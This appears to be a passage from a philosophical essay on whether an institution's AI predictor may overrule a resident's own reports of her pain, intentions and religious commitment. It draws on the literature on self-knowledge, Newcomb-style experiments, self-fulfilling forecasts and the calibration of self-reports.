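Moran uses the gambler to show how one person can take both views of the same resolution. In a passage that Josep Corbí quotes in *The Mud of Experience and Kinds of Awareness*, Moran says that in deciding to stop, the gambler committed himself to avoiding the tables. But the gambler also knows his own past, and in light of it his resolve is just another fact about his psychology, which may be strong or weak. He can go wrong by relying on either view alone. If he only estimates the strength of his resolution, he is waiting to see what he will do instead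 of deciding. If he tells himself that he is free and that his past doesn't count, he will probably walk into the casino without taking any precautions.

In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), Berislav Marušić asks whether someone in this position can sincerely promise to change. Suppose a smoker promises her partner that she will quit, knowing that most attempts fail and that three of her own have. Believing she will succeed seems to mean ignoring the evidence, but without that belief her promise seems insincere.

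Marušić answers that when an action is up to a person, she may settle whether she will do it by considering whether to do it. If a smoker has good reason to quit and decides to, she can reasonably believe that she will, even though an onlooker with the same evidence should doubt it. If she went only by her record, she would be treating her own action as something that happens to her. Her record still matters, because she can use it to judge how hard quitting will be and what help she needs. If she ignored it and kept a packet of cigarettes in the kitchen, she would not be taking her promise seriously.

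His answer leaves her in an awkward position, because she has told her partner that she won't relapse, yet she treats relapse as a real possibility when she arranges for help in case it happens. She would also be unwise to bet the rent on her success. Her partner may reasonably want more than the promise to try that a critic could recommend, since she would keep that promise even if she tried for a week and gave up.

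If Marušić is right, the resident can say "I will not give it up" without being dishonest or irrational, even if she abandoned an evening class and a choir after earlier changes of schedule. But his argument gives the predictor no reason to raise its estimate. The predictor may be justified in giving her a 20 per cent chance of holding out, and she may still be right not to adopt that figure as her own answer.

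### Interpreting oneself

Carruthers denies that people have the direct hold on their attitudes that agentialists describe. On his theory, we understand other people with a "mindreading" system, which infers what someone thinks from what we see and hear and what we know about the situation. We use the same system on ourselves. The only difference, according to *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others* (2011), an essay on the National Humanities Center's website, is that we have extra material, such as inner speech and mental images. When the words "I'm not giving that up" go through the resident's head, she has to interpret them, much as the official does when she says them aloud.

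An agentialist might reply that this describes only the brain's machinery, and that the person herself simply makes up her mind. Philosophers who believe that we see the world directly respond similarly to vision science. The essay rejects this defence for self-knowledge, claiming the evidence shows that knowledge of our own thoughts is the same in kind as knowledge of other people's. Experiments like those on choice blindness fit the theory well.

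Carruthers has also argued that the sentence in the resident's head isn't a decision, because a real decision would settle what to do without further reasoning. "I'm not giving that up" affects her conduct only if she also wants to do what she has told herself she will do. This is a serious objection to any agentialist who identifies deciding with a conscious moment. It is less damaging to the claim that she is the one who settles the matter, because the wish to stand by what she has told herself is also hers, and the predictor's forecast still plays no part.

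In *Self-Knowledge for Humans* (2014), Quassim Cassam objects that agentialists concentrate on easy cases, such as knowing that you believe it is raining. People care much more about what he calls substantial self-knowledge, which includes knowledge of their characters, abilities and deeper values, and they need evidence for it. He also complains that many theories assume a perfectly rational person whose attitudes, unlike those of real people, always follow her reasons.

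Krista Lawlor's example of a woman named Katherine shows how such evidence might work. Standing by her son's crib, Katherine finds herself thinking "have another". She can't tell from the words alone whether she wants a second child or is just daydreaming. So she imagines holding a newborn, notices that this makes her happy, and concludes that she does want one. Moran's followers would say that she could also decide whether to have another child, but deciding wouldn't tell her how much she wants one.

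The resident's statement has a similar division. She can settle whether she intends to keep her day of worship by deciding, but she can't settle that way how much her religion matters to her, or whether she would keep going if her friends moved to another congregation. She may never have found out, because she has always worshipped with them. The predictor's estimate might be better than hers, especially if it draws on data about what other worshippers did when their friends left. Cassam's argument therefore gives the administration much more reason to doubt claims such as "my faith is the most important thing in my life" than to doubt that she intends to refuse the shift.

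### Why a decision may not be enough

People may also sincerely affirm an attitude that hardly affects what they do. Christopher Peacocke describes someone who judges, for excellent reasons, that foreign degrees are as good as those from her own country, but whose hiring decisions show that she doesn't really believe it. The resident might say just as sincerely that she is committed to keeping her day of worship, yet accept every invitation that falls on it.

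Georges Rey handles such cases by separating the attitudes people avow from those that explain their behaviour. On this view the resident and the predictor could both be right, because they would be describing different attitudes. Moran objects that this removes the conflict. Someone who stands up for her day of worship and keeps skipping it is at odds with herself, and she would not be if she merely had two unrelated attitudes. The course notes include the question of why two different kinds of attitude couldn't clash, and Moran's argument doesn't seem to rule this out. But he is surely right that she can't dismiss her absences as irrelevant to what she says.

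Corbí objects that Moran leaves too little room for indirect ways of changing oneself. Moran replies that someone trying to quit smoking may well need outside help as well as a decision, and that there is nothing wrong with using it. But she then has to consider what will work and watch the results, as she would when trying to influence somebody else. Until she sees the results, she can't speak about her attitude with first-person authority. So if the resident says, "I've asked my sister to drive me there every week, because otherwise I'll give in," she has told the administration that she intends to go and that she doubts her own resolve, which the predictor has a record of judging at least as well as she does.

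A person can also fail to act on a commitment and still have it. Akeel Bilgrami describes having a commitment as being prepared to criticise ourselves when we fail to live up to it, and to try to do better. By this standard, the resident still has her commitment if she works one shift on her day of worship, is ashamed of it and refuses the next one that falls on that day. If she works the shift and never thinks about it again, she may not have had the commitment.

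This affects what the administration can conclude from a correct forecast. Suppose that three months from now she is working the full schedule. She may have reconsidered and decided that the day mattered less than she thought. She may have meant to refuse and lost her nerve. Or she may still be committed but unable to risk her wages. She has given up the commitment only if she reconsidered, but her attendance record would look the same in all three cases.

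### Asking to be an exception

Courts face a version of the same problem when they judge a person on evidence about people like him. In a well-known example from the legal scholar Charles Nesson, 24 of the 25 prisoners in a yard attack a guard and the other one hides. Nobody can tell who hid, and a prosecutor charges one prisoner at random. The chance that he is guilty is 96 per cent. Most people think a court shouldn't convict him on that evidence, though they might accept the word of an eyewitness who was less than 96 per cent reliable. A common explanation is that the figure describes the prisoners as a group and gives no particular reason to think that this one took part.

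Doyle's *Listening to algorithms* (2024) connects this with self-knowledge. It starts from the thought that handing an inquiry into one's own mind to an AI is somehow out of place. Doyle compares this unease with the unease about algorithms in criminal law. In both cases, people feel entitled to count as an exception to a verdict based on a certain kind of evidence. Doyle argues that agentialism can justify that feeling about self-knowledge, and takes this as a reason to accept agentialism.

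The comparison is imperfect, but the main difference favours the resident. Nothing the prisoner decides at his trial can change whether he attacked the guard. The resident hasn't yet worked or refused the shift, so when she asks the administration to treat her as an exception, she can still become one. But the predictor has years of data about her in particular, so its evidence is much more individual than the prosecutor's. An agentialist would answer that she still has to make this decision, however complete the record of her past ones.

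Other explanations of the unease don't need agentialism. Renée Jorgensen, writing about police forces that use crime statistics to estimate the risk particular people pose, takes the right to "be treated as an individual" to be a matter of fairness. The right allows statistical prediction, but people must be able to anticipate which facts about them will count and to avoid those facts through their choices. It also rules out treating characteristics they didn't choose as evidence that they broke the law. If unfairness of this kind is the whole source of the unease, the administration could remove it by publishing the predictor's inputs and limiting them to things residents can change. Doyle's argument depends on some unease remaining after that. For many people it probably would, since being told exactly how a system worked out your religious commitments doesn't make its answer a substitute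 for yours. But the remaining unease could be a prejudice, so the comparison supports agentialism without proving it.

Legal practice may be moving the other way. Geddes argues in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that as judges rely more on algorithms, statistical predictions displace knowledge of people's intentions and motives. She says data science discounts the first-person view that has traditionally supported individual testimony, partly because people can't consciously manipulate behavioural data as they can their own statements. That is a fair reason to prefer such data to a defendant's account of what he did last year, but a weaker one when someone says what she has decided, because saying so is often how she commits herself. Philosophers still debate whether an AI could be an authority on our minds at all. Ning Fan denied it in a 2025 response to another paper by Doyle, who has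 replied.

### What the ruler learns from a decision

A shop might predict that a customer will buy the same coffee again, and it can sensibly put a bag aside for her. It may not charge her card before she orders, even if the prediction is certain to be right. In that case the shop learns nothing new from her order, but it has no sale without one. Similarly, an election forecast that was always correct would not put anybody in office.

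The resident has authority over her day of worship partly because the decision is hers to make. The predictor may forecast that decision, and her announcing it may add no information. The administration still can't treat a forecast that she will agree as her agreement, so it has to ask her before recording that she accepts the schedule.

McGeer traces this kind of authority to people's ability to shape their own states of mind, rather than to how accurately they observe them. She argues that we owe people deference about their attitudes insofar as we treat them as rational and responsible. In an earlier paper, she compares statements about our own attitudes to predictions that we have the power to make true. When the resident says she is committed to her day of worship, she takes on an obligation to act accordingly or tell people she has changed her mind, so others can plan around what she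 said.

McGeer's account also helps answer a common complaint about agentialism, that controlling something isn't the same as knowing about it. A cook knows that she is making a pie for dinner largely because she is the one making it. A guest who has eaten there often might predict that she will burn it, but that wouldn't be a good reason to tell her that she isn't making a pie.

The administration should separate three questions that "I will not give it up" combines. It could ask the resident whether she intends to keep the day, how important it is to her compared with other things, and how likely she thinks she is to be keeping it in three months. It should accept a sincere answer about her intention unless it has strong evidence that she is confused. To judge importance, it should also consider what she has given up for the day in the past. It can reasonably prefer the predictor's estimate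 of the likelihood to hers. If she answers the question about her intention with "I just can't imagine stopping", the administration should notice that this is a prediction and that she may not have decided anything yet.

### Showing her the forecast

So far the administration has not told the resident its forecast. If it does, she can take it into account when she decides. Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, argued in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960) that no forecast of a choice is binding on a chooser who hears it, even if her brain is as predictable as a clock.

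MacKay assumes that whenever a person's beliefs change, her brain changes too. Suppose the predictor has a complete description of the resident's brain this morning and correctly calculates that she will agree to work on her day of worship. Her colleagues would be right to believe this forecast as long as she knows nothing about it. But if an official shows it to her and she believes it, her brain is no longer in the state that the predictor described, so the calculation is out of date.

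The predictor might allow for this by calculating what her brain would be like if she believed the forecast. But even if it finds a description that would be correct in that case, the description is wrong if she rejects it, so she has made no mistake in rejecting it. MacKay concludes that no complete description exists that she would be right to believe and wrong to disbelieve, although her colleagues can have a true forecast about her.

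MacKay's argument works better for a complete description of her brain than for a simple forecast of what she will do. If she would agree to work whether or not she believed the forecast, "You will agree" would be true either way, she would be wrong to reject it, and the argument wouldn't apply. MacKay also doesn't claim to have shown that her choice has no physical cause, since he allows that an onlooker could predict it. His argument is most useful to her while she is undecided and the forecast might affect what she does. She can then treat the forecast as one more thing to consider, and she doesn't have to accept it as a report of how her deliberation has already ended.

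### A published poll and a contrary resident

An announced forecast can still come true if the forecaster allows for people's reactions. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, showed this for elections in 1954. Suppose 60 per cent of voters intend to vote for a candidate, but some of them sympathise with underdogs. For every point by which a published poll puts her above 50, she loses half a point. If P is the published figure and V is her actual vote, then

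V = 60 − 0.5(P − 50)

If the pollster publishes the true figure for voters' intentions, 60 per cent, she gets only 55 per cent. If he publishes 55, she gets 57.5. To be right, he has to publish a figure that her vote will then match. Setting her vote, V, equal to the published figure, P, gives 1.5P = 85, or P = 56.7. Mathematicians call such a value a *fixed point*.

Simon proved that some published figure will always match the vote, as long as the vote changes smoothly with the figure. The vote can't fall below a published 0 percent or rise above a published 100 percent, so at some figure in that range the two must be equal. To find that figure, the pollster still has to know how voters will react, which is hard to learn before an election.

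There may also be several fixed points. Suppose residents tend to do what they expect everyone else to do about the new schedule. If the administration publishes a forecast that 30 per cent or fewer will comply, only 10 per cent do. If it publishes 70 or more, 90 per cent do. Between those figures, each extra point in the forecast adds two points to compliance. Published forecasts of 10, 50 and 90 per cent would then all come true. An administration that published 90 could claim perfect accuracy, though it had in effect chosen the result.

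Simon's method fails for a single resident who always does the opposite of what the administration announces. Forecasting either compliance or refusal makes the forecast false, and no forecast between the two would come true once announced. Announcing a probability that she will comply doesn't help if she complies whenever the figure is below 50 per cent and refuses otherwise. Her actual probability of complying is then always 100 per cent or zero, and never matches the figure announced. Simon's proof needs her behaviour to change smoothly with the forecast, but it jumps at 50 per cent.

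In a large group, such jumps can cancel out. Suppose each of 1,000 residents complies unless the published compliance rate is above her personal limit. If the limits are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, publishing a forecast of 50 percent makes half of them comply. The forecast is correct for the group, even though each resident would reverse her choice if the figure were high or low enough.

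The contrary resident is also easy to predict in secret. An administration that knows her habit can announce that she will comply while privately predicting, correctly, that she will refuse. It could even get her to work the shift by announcing that she will refuse. Defying forecasts therefore gives her no real authority over what she does. If she instead keeps her day of worship because she thinks it worth keeping, she will keep it whatever the administration announces, and the administration could truthfully tell her in advance that she will.

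### When people believe that an AI has predicted them

Experiments by Naito and Shirado (2026) suggest that people may change their choices merely because they know a forecast exists. Their paper, *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, adapted Newcomb's paradox, a philosophers' puzzle about a being that predicts what you will choose. Box A contained $1. Box B contained $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that she would take both. The participant didn't know the prediction, but she knew that her choice couldn't change what was in Box B. Taking both boxes therefore always paid $1 more than taking only Box B.

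| Experiment | What people thought determined Box B | Share who took only Box B |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (200 people) | A random wheel | 26% |
| | An AI's prediction | 41% |
| Study 2 (601 people) | A random generator | 15.3% |
| | An AI's prediction | 45% |
| | An AI's prediction, after a chat with it | 42% |

Across the two studies, the odds of leaving the dollar behind were 3.39 times as high when people thought an AI had predicted their choice. In the chat, a language model asked people about their attitudes to risk and regret, then said it knew what they would do. This made no detectable difference. The AI did not predict anything in any of the studies, so these results come from people's beliefs about AI.

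Naito and Shirado say that more than 40 per cent of participants treated the AI as an authority on their behaviour. That seems too high, because between 15 and 26 per cent left the dollar even when the process was random. The AI probably accounts only for the difference, which was 15 percentage points in Study 1 and nearly 30 in Study 2.

Leaving the dollar isn't necessarily foolish. Some decision theorists think you should treat your own choice as evidence of what a good predictor has already done. If the AI is right with probability q, someone reasoning this way expects 3q dollars from taking only Box B and 1 + 3(1 − q) from taking both, so Box B alone is better if q is above two-thirds. But participants in Study 2 put the AI's accuracy at about 62 per cent on average, which would make Box B alone worth $1.86 and both boxes worth $2.14. Those who left the dollar didn't rate the AI as significantly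 more accurate than those who took it did. Some may have trusted the AI enough to justify their choice, but this calculation doesn't seem to explain the overall pattern. Naito and Shirado suggest that people also differ in how closely they tie their actions to what they expected themselves to do.

A third study used imaginary situations closer to the resident's. In one, a company offers you a job only if it predicts that you won't interview elsewhere. It has already made its prediction and its decision when a rival company invites you to an interview. Across three such stories, people gave up the extra opportunity in 10.6 per cent of cases when there was no prediction, 26.7 per cent when an AI had made one, and 36.6 per cent when a human expert had. The effect is therefore not unique to AI, though an administration could use AI to make predictions about far more people than human experts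 could.

In the last study, 201 people played five rounds and learned the prediction after each one. For half of them the AI always predicted that they would take only Box B, and for the others it always predicted both boxes. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent, although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Much of the rise can be explained more simply. People in the second group could learn that Box B was always empty and start taking the sure dollar. But 30.6 per cent of them still left the dollar in the last round, twice the share in the random condition of Study 2.

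The result for the group whose Box B was always full is more worrying. They could have earned an extra dollar each round by taking both boxes, but the share who took only Box B stayed about the same. Anyone who took only Box B every round saw the AI predict correctly every round. A resident who complies because she is told the predictor foresaw it would be in the same position, and her compliance would also improve the predictor's record.

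One dollar is a much smaller stake than a day of worship, and people may resist a forecast about something they have cared about for years. But Naito and Shirado point out that an AI with a proven record might have a stronger effect than their pretend one. Until someone tests this, the administration shouldn't tell the resident that it has predicted her choice and then treat her compliance as proof that she was never really committed. It should ask for her decision before mentioning any forecast, and it should check the predictor's accuracy on residents who don't know their choices have been predicted.

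## Deciding when a model may overrule a person

Suppose the predictor has been running for a year, and the resident rates her back pain 2 out of 10 when the predictor estimates 7. It learned what a 7 looks like from her earlier ratings. If all its information about her pain goes back to what she said, how could it show that she was wrong?

### What a thermometer can correct

People faced the same puzzle with thermometers. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, describes how people first judged heat by touch. They trusted the earliest instruments because the readings mostly rose when things felt hotter, and later let the instruments overrule touch. Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*. Each new standard starts from the old one, agrees with it in most cases, and corrects it in some of the rest.

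People already had reasons to want their sense of temperature corrected. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both into a lukewarm bowl, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermometer gives one reading for the bowl. Good thermometers also agree with each other and with events such as ice melting, which happens whether or not anyone touches it.

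Thermometers can even correct a mistake that everyone makes. A deep cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer to anyone who walks in, but a thermometer left there reads almost the same all year. We trust the thermometer because temperature has many effects besides the feeling of warmth, and because we can explain the feeling by the much colder or hotter air the visitor has just left.

But the cellar does feel warm in January, whatever the thermometer reads. People learned to separate temperature from felt warmth, and made the thermometer the standard for temperature only. So the comparison helps the administration much more with "my back is injured" than with "my back hurts", where the feeling itself is in dispute.

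### One stray rating, and an error in all of them

A model that learned from someone's ratings can still catch an error in one of them. Suppose the resident's ratings scatter around her real level of pain with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the predictor's estimates with a standard deviation of 1. If the two errors are independent, the best estimate gives the predictor four times as much weight as her rating. On the morning when she writes 2 and the predictor estimates 7, the best estimate is (4 × 7 + 2) / 5, or 6.

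The administration can work out both error sizes without ever observing the pain itself. If it asks her twice within five minutes, the two ratings will typically differ by about 2.8 points, which implies an error of 2 in each. The predictor's estimates will typically differ from her new ratings by about 2.2 points, slightly more than her own errors would produce, and the excess implies an error of 1 in the predictor. (If she remembers her first answer and repeats it, this method will make her look more consistent than she is.)

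Even here, the administration shouldn't discard her rating. Philosophers who write about expertise disagree over whether an authority's judgment should replace your other evidence or be combined with it. Combining them works better here, because the combined estimate has a typical error of 0.89, compared with 1 for the predictor alone. The gap of 5 points also doesn't show that anything is wrong with her. With errors of these sizes, a gap at least that large will occur about one day in 40.

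Now suppose she dislikes complaining and always writes 2 points less than she feels. After 400 ratings, the random errors will average out to about 0.1 of a point, but her average rating will still be 2 points too low, and so will the predictor's estimates.

| | Her pain | Her rating | Predictor's estimate | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stray rating | 7 | 2 | 7 | 6.0 |
| She always understates, ordinary day | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
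| She always understates, one candid day | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6.4 |

On an ordinary day, the resident understates her rating and the predictor matches it exactly, so both are wrong. When she answers candidly with an 8, the administration "corrects" her accurate rating to 6.4. Collecting more of her ratings would only make the predictor more confident in its mistake, and adding other residents' ratings wouldn't help if they all understate too.

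The administration can find a shared error if it can remove the cause. If residents understate their pain because they fear losing shifts, they should give higher pain ratings to an outside doctor in confidence. If they understate it to everyone in all circumstances, the data will not show it.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman called the general difficulty "the problem of calibration". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that brain measures of pain depend on people's reports, so we have to use introspection to test how reliable introspection is, by checking whether its results fit together and fit other evidence. It also reports no clear consensus on how to weigh these results and evidence. If Spener is right that reliability depends on the setting, an error rate that the administration measured while the resident was attending closely to her back may not apply to a passing remark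 she makes about it.

Gualtiero Piccinini is more hopeful. In *Data from Introspective Reports* (2003), he argues that scientists can judge people's reports about their own minds as we do in ordinary life, but more carefully. We accept some of these reports, reject some, and revise some before accepting them, usually with reasons. He later compared a person who reports on her own mind to a measuring instrument, whose readings anyone can record and check by public methods.

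His approach makes it important to know how a reading came about. Suppose that on the morning of the stray rating, the administration had printed the form with the scale reversed, so that 0 meant the worst pain. Her 2 should then count as an 8, and the combined estimate becomes 7.2. If the administration didn't know about the misprint, it could still tell that her rating was probably too low, but it would have settled on an estimate of 6. It could have discovered the misprint by asking her.

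Goldman's and Piccinini's checks both work on isolated reports. Neither gives the administration a way to reject people's reports of pain wholesale, because the predictor's estimates of pain are estimates of those reports, taken together.

### Rorty and the end of a practice

In *Incorrigibility as the Mark of the Mental* (1970), Richard Rorty argued that a person's report of a sensation is incorrigible when the community has no accepted procedure for overruling it. The usual definition is stricter, requiring that nobody could ever have sufficient grounds to correct the report. Rorty thought that people had adopted the practice of treating these reports as incorrigible, and that they might one day abandon it altogether if they got better instruments.

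He also suggested how the practice might have begun. When someone's behaviour conflicted with her sincere report, people found that they made better sense of what she did overall by going with the report. After enough such cases, they stopped trying to overrule these reports. If that is right, self-reports gained their authority because they helped explain behaviour better than the conflicting evidence did, and they might lose it to a better predictor. *Brainreading of perceptual experiences* similarly suggests that a scientist with a brain scanner might come to know better than you do what you are seeing, or even hallucinating.

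High overall accuracy isn't enough to justify letting a predictor overrule a person, because most of it comes from cases in which the two agree. Suppose that residents answer "does your back hurt?" 10,000 times. The predictor agrees with them 9,700 times, and for simplicity both are right whenever they agree. In the 300 conflicts, the predictor is right 180 times and the residents 120 times. Their overall accuracy is nearly equal, at 98.8 per cent for the predictor and 98.2 per cent for the residents, even though the predictor is right in 60 per cent of the conflicts.

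Even that figure may hide a difference that matters.

| Conflict | Cases | Predictor right |
|---|---|---|
| Resident says it hurts, predictor says it doesn't | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| Resident says she is fine, predictor says it hurts | 100 | 80 (80%) |

This record would give the administration good reason to check on people who say they are fine, but not to dismiss a complaint. If dismissing real pain is three times as bad as acting on a false complaint, then when a person reports pain and the predictor finds none, the predictor would have to be right more than 75 per cent of the time before the administration should side with it. It would also need that record for the same kind of pain in people like the resident, because finding errors in young athletes' reports of sudden pain doesn't show that it would be right about her.

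Somebody also has to decide who was right each time the resident and the predictor disagreed. The fairest method might be an unhurried interview the next day, by an interviewer who doesn't know what the predictor estimated. Showing the resident the estimate first would defeat the purpose, since people readily adopt a wrong account of themselves from someone they trust. But the interview still relies on what she says after more thought. A record of this kind could therefore end the automatic acceptance of quick answers on a form, but her considered answer would remain the standard.

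Rorty would probably not have worried about this. He thought that if people began to let scanners overrule reports of mental states, and this gave them a better theory of human behaviour, they would not have missed any further fact. He even allowed that they might conclude there had never been any mental events, since he thought an event was mental only if the person's own report of it could not be overruled. He may be right about how the practice of deferring to such reports could end, but his account does little to help us tell whether it ended for a good reason or because, for example, an administration stopped believing complaints to save money.

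### An explanation of how she went wrong

On Doyle's account of first-person authority, a good record wouldn't be enough to overrule the resident. Doyle argues that to reject someone's statement about her current conscious mental state, a listener needs both evidence that the statement is false and evidence for a specific explanation of how she went wrong.

Doyle illustrates the difference with two remarks from a friend. If your friend says that Tom is upset because the Houston Astros lost, and you know that Tom doesn't follow baseball, you may disbelieve the remark without any idea why your friend got it wrong. But if your friend says, "I want a cup of coffee," and you know that your friend never drinks coffee, you have some evidence against the statement, but Doyle thinks you should still accept it unless you can also account for the mistake. Your friend might be drunk, self-deceived, or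 pretending in order to fit in. You don't have to state the explanation, and it may turn out to be false, as long as your evidence supports it.

If the predictor only has a record of the resident's behaviour, the administration is like someone who knows that a friend never drinks coffee. More data make it more likely that the resident's statement is false, but they don't by themselves explain the error, as the reversed form does. The rule also protects only what she says about her pain, her current satisfaction and her intentions, not her theory about the schedule, her memory of last year or her forecast for the spring.

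In *Still Pessimistic About First-Person Authority*, Wolfgang Barz (2023) argues that the rule is either wrong or empty. He first imagines a listener who has watched too many conspiracy videos. A friend asks for coffee, but the listener notices him blinking oddly and concludes that aliens have implanted a device that distorts the friend's judgments about what he wants. The listener thinks his evidence supports this explanation, but he obviously shouldn't reject the request. Barz accepts that Doyle can answer this case by requiring evidence that really does support the explanation.

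His second case is harder to answer. Ralph is a professor who says he believes that men and women are equally intelligent, but consistently treats women as less able. He may be lying to keep his colleagues' respect, or deceiving himself to protect his good opinion of himself. If the evidence supports both explanations equally, it doesn't entitle us to either, so Doyle's rule requires us to believe him, which seems absurd.

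Doyle could require only that *some* explanation exist. Barz replies that this adds nothing, because every mistake has a cause. Anyone with evidence that Ralph's statement is false already has evidence that something explains it.

A requirement between these two seems to avoid both objections. The listener could be required to have evidence, separate from the disagreement itself, that one of a few recognised kinds of error has occurred. Ralph's listeners have such evidence because they know what he would lose by admitting his view to his colleagues or to himself, and his statement is false whichever admission he is avoiding. The alien theorist lacks such evidence, and so does an administration that can say only "the predictor is usually right, so something must have gone wrong with her."

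The rule that an administration must name a person's error before overruling her may still be too strong as an account of knowledge. If a predictor had been right in 999 of the last 1,000 conflicts of exactly this kind, it would seem stubborn to disbelieve it until somebody explained the latest one. But the rule is a good one for governing, because naming the error gives the resident something she can answer and an outsider something to check. With a record that good, the administration should also be able to find out what usually goes wrong.

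In *Knowing and Expressing Ourselves* (2021), Benjamin Winokur describes authority as a special sort of deference that we owe to people who speak about their current mental states. He later proposed that when a listener has no other evidence, a person's own statement about her mental state gives the listener more justification for believing it than someone else's statement would. If Susan says she has a toothache, Herold has more reason to believe it than if Peggy tells him so.

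Barz objects that Herold would need the same further evidence in both cases to reach the highest level of justification, such as seeing Susan avoid chewing, finding tooth decay and getting a brain scan. He concludes that Herold must have started from the same level in both. This doesn't follow, because the same evidence could be enough to raise him to the highest level from different starting levels. Winokur's difference in degree would matter most when there is little other evidence, and it would shrink as the predictor's data improved.

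### Asking a machine about one's own mind

In the abstract of *Might Technology Undermine First-Person Authority?* (*Erkenntnis*, 2024), posted on PhilPeople, Doyle answers the title's question with "No." Doyle sets out a condition for when it is rational to treat a source as an authority. AI doesn't meet that condition when we use it to know our own minds, because of transparency, the habit of answering questions about our attitudes by thinking about the world. Doyle therefore thinks nobody should rely on a machine to know what they believe, want or intend.

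Ning Fan responded with *Why AI is not an Epistemic Authority Regarding Our Own Minds* (2025), and Doyle replied in *Don't Take their Word for it*. Doyle shares the conclusion in Fan's title, so they agree on the question that matters most to the administration. Neither argues that a machine could replace the resident as the authority on what she believes.

But Doyle's argument protects her less than it may seem to. It covers beliefs, desires and intentions, but not her back pain. It also concerns what is rational for the resident herself, who still has to make up her mind whatever the machine predicts. An official who only wants to know what she thinks could rationally rely on the machine if it had a good enough record.

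Another of Doyle's papers, *Aiding Self-Knowledge* (2019), helps explain what such a machine might get right. Doyle asks why an expert on someone's mind, such as a therapist, can't always simply tell her what is in it, and answers that the expert's knowledge may be about attitudes she would hold in other circumstances. If the predictor indicates that the resident no longer cares about her religion, it may have detected what she would conclude after a month of honest reflection. The administration could suggest that she think about it, but it would be a mistake to record that conclusion as her present view.

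### A patient who denies the diagnosis

In psychiatry, data about patients can already conflict with what they say about themselves. *Digital phenotyping* uses data from phones and other devices to infer someone's mental state. A patient's phone might show that she moves less, sleeps badly and rarely calls anyone, which suggests depression, while she says that she isn't depressed. In *First-person disavowals of digital phenotyping and epistemic injustice in psychiatry* (2023), Stephanie Slack and Linda Barclay discuss such cases and argue that the technology could make clinicians even more willing to dismiss what psychiatric patients say, which they already tend to discount.

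She may be wrong to deny that she is depressed, and early treatment might help her. But a broken ankle or a new baby could also produce that record, and she is the obvious person to ask. The worst response would be to treat her denial as another symptom, on the grounds that depressed people often don't realise they are ill.

A clinician who treats both a denial and an admission of depression as confirmation is making a mistake, because the probability of depression after the patient answers, averaged over the two possible answers, has to equal the probability before. Suppose that the phone data make depression 50 per cent likely, and that among people with such data, 60 per cent of those who are depressed would deny it and 95 per cent of those who aren't depressed would. A denial then lowers the probability to 39 per cent, and an admission raises it to 89 per cent. A denial would be evidence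 of depression only if depressed people denied it more often than people who aren't depressed, and in that case an admission would be evidence against it.

The administration can check its own decisions for the same fault. If it takes the resident's anger at the forecast as a sign that the forecast is uncomfortably accurate, and would have taken her calm as acceptance, then nothing she does can count in her favour. An explanation that would fit every objector is equally suspect. "People always dislike a new schedule" applies to people whether or not their backs hurt, so it is no reason to think that hers doesn't.

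Other signs appear only in the totals. Random errors should go in both directions. If the administration has changed 100 pain ratings and lowered 90 of them, either residents exaggerate or the predictor underestimates pain, and the administration has to find out which. It should worry more if the changes save it money.

The administration should also keep the original ratings. Suppose it replaces the resident's pain rating of 2 with the predictor's 6, then trains the next predictor on the altered records. The new predictor will partly learn to reproduce the old one's estimates, so its measured accuracy will rise even if it is no better at estimating pain. If this continues for long enough, the predictor might score almost perfectly while the records no longer contain any information about residents' back pain.

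Slack and Barclay call the danger *epistemic injustice*, a wrong done to someone as a person who knows things. The usual example is a listener who, out of prejudice, gives a speaker less credit than she deserves. *First-person Authority and Epistemic Injustice* (Borgoni, 2025) argues that this category is too narrow for a refusal to defer to what people say about their own minds, because the refusal harms them more generally, as autonomous agents. If Borgoni is right, the administration could wrong the resident without any prejudice, and perhaps even when its estimate was accurate, by treating her only as something to measure and disregarding what she had to say.

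### When the report adds nothing

If the predictor could forecast everything the resident would say about her back, so that her reports added no information, would she still have any authority?

On one familiar view, we defer to a person about her own mind because she knows it best, much as we defer to a geologist about rocks, and we should stop when somebody else knows it better. Deference after that point would only be politeness. But Doyle points out that we can reject what an expert says without explaining how she went wrong. If our statements about our own minds get stronger protection than that, expertise doesn't seem to explain all of that protection.

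The philosopher Fleur Jongepier holds that people can have first-person authority even when they lack self-knowledge. Talia Mae Bettcher similarly argues that people have ethical authority about their own gender, so dismissing what they say about themselves wrongs them and is not just a poor use of evidence.

Anton syndrome shows that people can be wrong about their own condition and still be owed a say in their treatment. People with the syndrome have lost their sight through brain damage but insist that they can see. They walk into furniture and describe things that aren't there. Their doctors are right not to believe them, and have a good explanation of the error. But the doctors still can't operate without their consent, and should listen when a patient says that a treatment is unbearable.

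So the word "authority" covers two things here. One is a presumption that a person's statements are true, and the first view seems right that this can't survive good evidence that she doesn't know what she is talking about. The other is her standing to make requests and demand answers, which people often do when they talk about themselves. If a dentist has a perfect pain monitor, a patient who says "that hurts" tells him nothing new, but he still has to stop because she has also made a request. A complaint can likewise demand an answer from someone who already knew about the problem. Jongepier's view is right that this standing doesn't depend on the speaker being better informed than the listener.

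The standing is weaker than a right to be believed. The dentist may explain that there is one minute left and ask whether to go on. The standing gives the resident a right to an answer about her back. It gives her more when she talks about her day of worship, because in stating an intention she may be making the decision, which a forecast cannot do for her.

### The resident's claims

The administration may therefore overrule some parts of her objection and not others.

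| What she says | May the predictor overrule it? | What the administration would need |
|---|---|---|
| "My back hurts" | Only in a particular instance | Separate evidence of a slip or a lie, and her answer to it |
| "I am less satisfied than last year" | The comparison, but hardly ever how she feels now | Her own ratings from last year |
| "The schedule is the cause" | Yes | A trial of different hours or a different chair |
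| "I will be just as miserable in the spring" | Yes, as a forecast | A better record than residents have at forecasting the same thing |
| "I will not give up my day of worship", as a decision | No | Only evidence that she is confused or insincere would count against it |
| The same words, as a forecast | Yes | A better record than residents have, with people who haven't heard its forecasts |

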